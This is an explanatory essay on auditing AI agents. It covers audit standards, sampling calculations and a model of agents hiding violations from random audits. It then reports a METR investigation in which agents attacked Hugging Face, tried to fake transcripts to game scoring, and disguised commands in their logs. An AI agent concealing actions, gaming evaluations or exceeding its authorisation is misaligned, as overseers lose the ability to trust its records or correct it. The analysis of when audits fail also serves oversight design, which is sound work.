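An auditor who gives a qualified opinion accepts the accounts except for a stated problem, while one who issues a disclaimer gives no opinion. The rows correspond roughly to "contradicted" and "undecidable", since ISA 705 also distinguishes proof of an error from a lack of proof. Under ISA 705, a lost record does not limit the audit, or by itself change the opinion, if the auditor can get sufficient evidence another way. If management blocks access to evidence, the auditor must ask it to stop, and in serious cases may have to resign.

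Financial auditing differs in how it treats the size of an error. Financial auditors ask whether an error is material, meaning large enough to influence the people who rely on the accounts, whereas a single exception is enough to contradict a claim about every email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets materiality and sampling aside and states that its verdicts are not assurance opinions. This strict rule is appropriate for an applicant refused without a review, because it doesn't help her that 99 percent of other applicants got one. A regulator that wants to know whether the lender's controls generally work would probably find the financial auditors' approach more useful.

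### Sampling for gaps that no rule detects

Automatic checks find only the gaps that their rules cover, so an auditor may also examine a random sample by hand. If 1 percent of decisions have a gap, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the auditor needs

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore has to sample 299 decisions. As long as the lender makes far more decisions than that, the total barely affects the sample size, but the rarity of gaps affects it heavily. If one decision in a thousand has a gap, the auditor has to sample 2,995.

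An auditor may fail to notice a gap in a sampled decision. If the auditor recognises only 80 percent of the gaps in the sample, the effective rate falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, and the required sample rises from 299 to 373. A sample with no gaps also doesn't prove that the remaining records have none. After finding no gaps in 299 decisions, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, which still allows for almost 100 gaps among 10,000 decisions.

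The auditor also has to choose the right list to sample from. An application with no records cannot appear in a sample drawn from the lender's log, but a list of refusal letters from the mail system would include it if the lender sent a letter. Sampling is also a poor way to resolve a particular complaint, since a sample of 299 decisions out of 10,000 has about a 3 percent chance of including A-2041.

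### Audits that an agent can anticipate

The calculations assume that an audit does not affect whether gaps occur, but an agent that can hide its actions might respond to the audit itself. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this possibility with an economic model, which Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* summarises. In the model, a provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent either stays within its authorisation or breaks the rules, and if it breaks them, it can spend effort hiding it.

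In the model, more frequent audits lead some agents to stop breaking the rules but give those that continue a stronger reason to hide what they do. A fall in detected violations could therefore mean that there are fewer violations or that the remaining ones are better hidden. The lender would have the same difficulty interpreting a decline if it flagged fewer gaps after announcing random audits.

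Gans and Holden also identify conditions under which occasional random audits deter every type of agent in their model. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not learn before it acts whether an audit will follow, and the provider must be able to build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective.

A simplified calculation, which is not the model's own, shows why surviving evidence matters so much. Let *p* be the chance of an audit, *q* the chance that the evidence survives, *F* the penalty and *B* the benefit of breaking the rule. Breaking it does not pay if

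*pqF* > *B*

With a 2 percent chance of an audit, a penalty of 100 and a benefit of 1, the expected penalty is 2 if the evidence always survives. This exceeds the benefit, so the audits deter the agent. If the evidence survives only 40 percent of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 and the audits no longer deter it. The provider could restore deterrence by raising the penalty to 200. But if the agent can erase everything, *q* is zero, and no penalty is large enough. In the full model, too, higher penalties alone cannot guarantee detection when the agent can easily erase all the evidence. A lender in that position should first move its records to where the agent cannot alter them, since auditing an editable log more often would achieve little.

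Gans and Holden discuss other remedies, including a smaller benefit from violations and credit for an agent that stops or discloses a problem. If an agent gets credit only for completing a task that turns out to be unsolvable, an unauthorised attempt can be more attractive than giving up, because at worst the agent loses a reward it was not going to get anyway. The model is a theoretical prediction of how agents would behave under certain incentives, and Gans and Holden have not tested it on deployed systems.

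### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, when the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Many mistakenly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, so they researched how to edit or fake them. This fits the model of Gans and Holden, although a single incident cannot confirm it.

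METR found that agents had successfully disguised one command as another in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. In the terms of ISA 315, these entries fail the test of occurrence, since the recorded command was not the one that ran. A search for missing records would not have found them, because every step had an entry.

The report is also a good example of how hard it is to interpret an absence when an investigator sees only part of the evidence. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. Several things are absent from the published report, for different reasons:

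| What is absent | Why | Does it show that a record is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity after 13 July | Outside the agreed dates | No, some of METR's data continue past that day |
| A later break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Outside the agreed subject | No |
| Most quotations from the agents' reasoning | OpenAI allowed thirty | No, METR had the originals |
| A small part of the agents' communication and activity | Not in the data that METR received | Unclear |
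| The work of many agents after early on 12 July | Their runs were cut off, and METR does not know why | Unclear |

METR's charts stop on 13 July because METR had agreed to leave out later records, which exist at least in part. Nothing in the report suggests that the agents stopped on that date, though a reader who didn't know the report's scope might conclude that they did.

The missing communication is harder to classify, because OpenAI might hold records of it that METR never received, or nobody might have recorded it. Some apparent gaps were certainly records that METR had not received. After METR pointed out in a draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts. Before that visit, an outsider could not have known whether those records existed.

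The cut-off on 12 July is harder to explain. A large share of two groups of agents stopped at the same time, although the groups had started at different times. A fixed time limit per run would have stopped the groups at different times, so a common cause, such as a person or a system fault, is more likely. An auditor flagging this gap would name the last entry in each transcript and ask OpenAI for the records of the system that starts and stops the agents.

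The transcripts were also so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, so its investigators may have overlooked activity in the data. An auditor who writes "we found no record" should therefore say whether they searched all the data, searched part of it, or relied on software that may have missed the record.

METR disclosed most of these limits itself. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also acknowledged weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether the misbehaviour can be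 traced to particular training runs. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. In the credit case, the door log would expire after two weeks, so an investigator could not wait until the end of either kind of investigation to save it.
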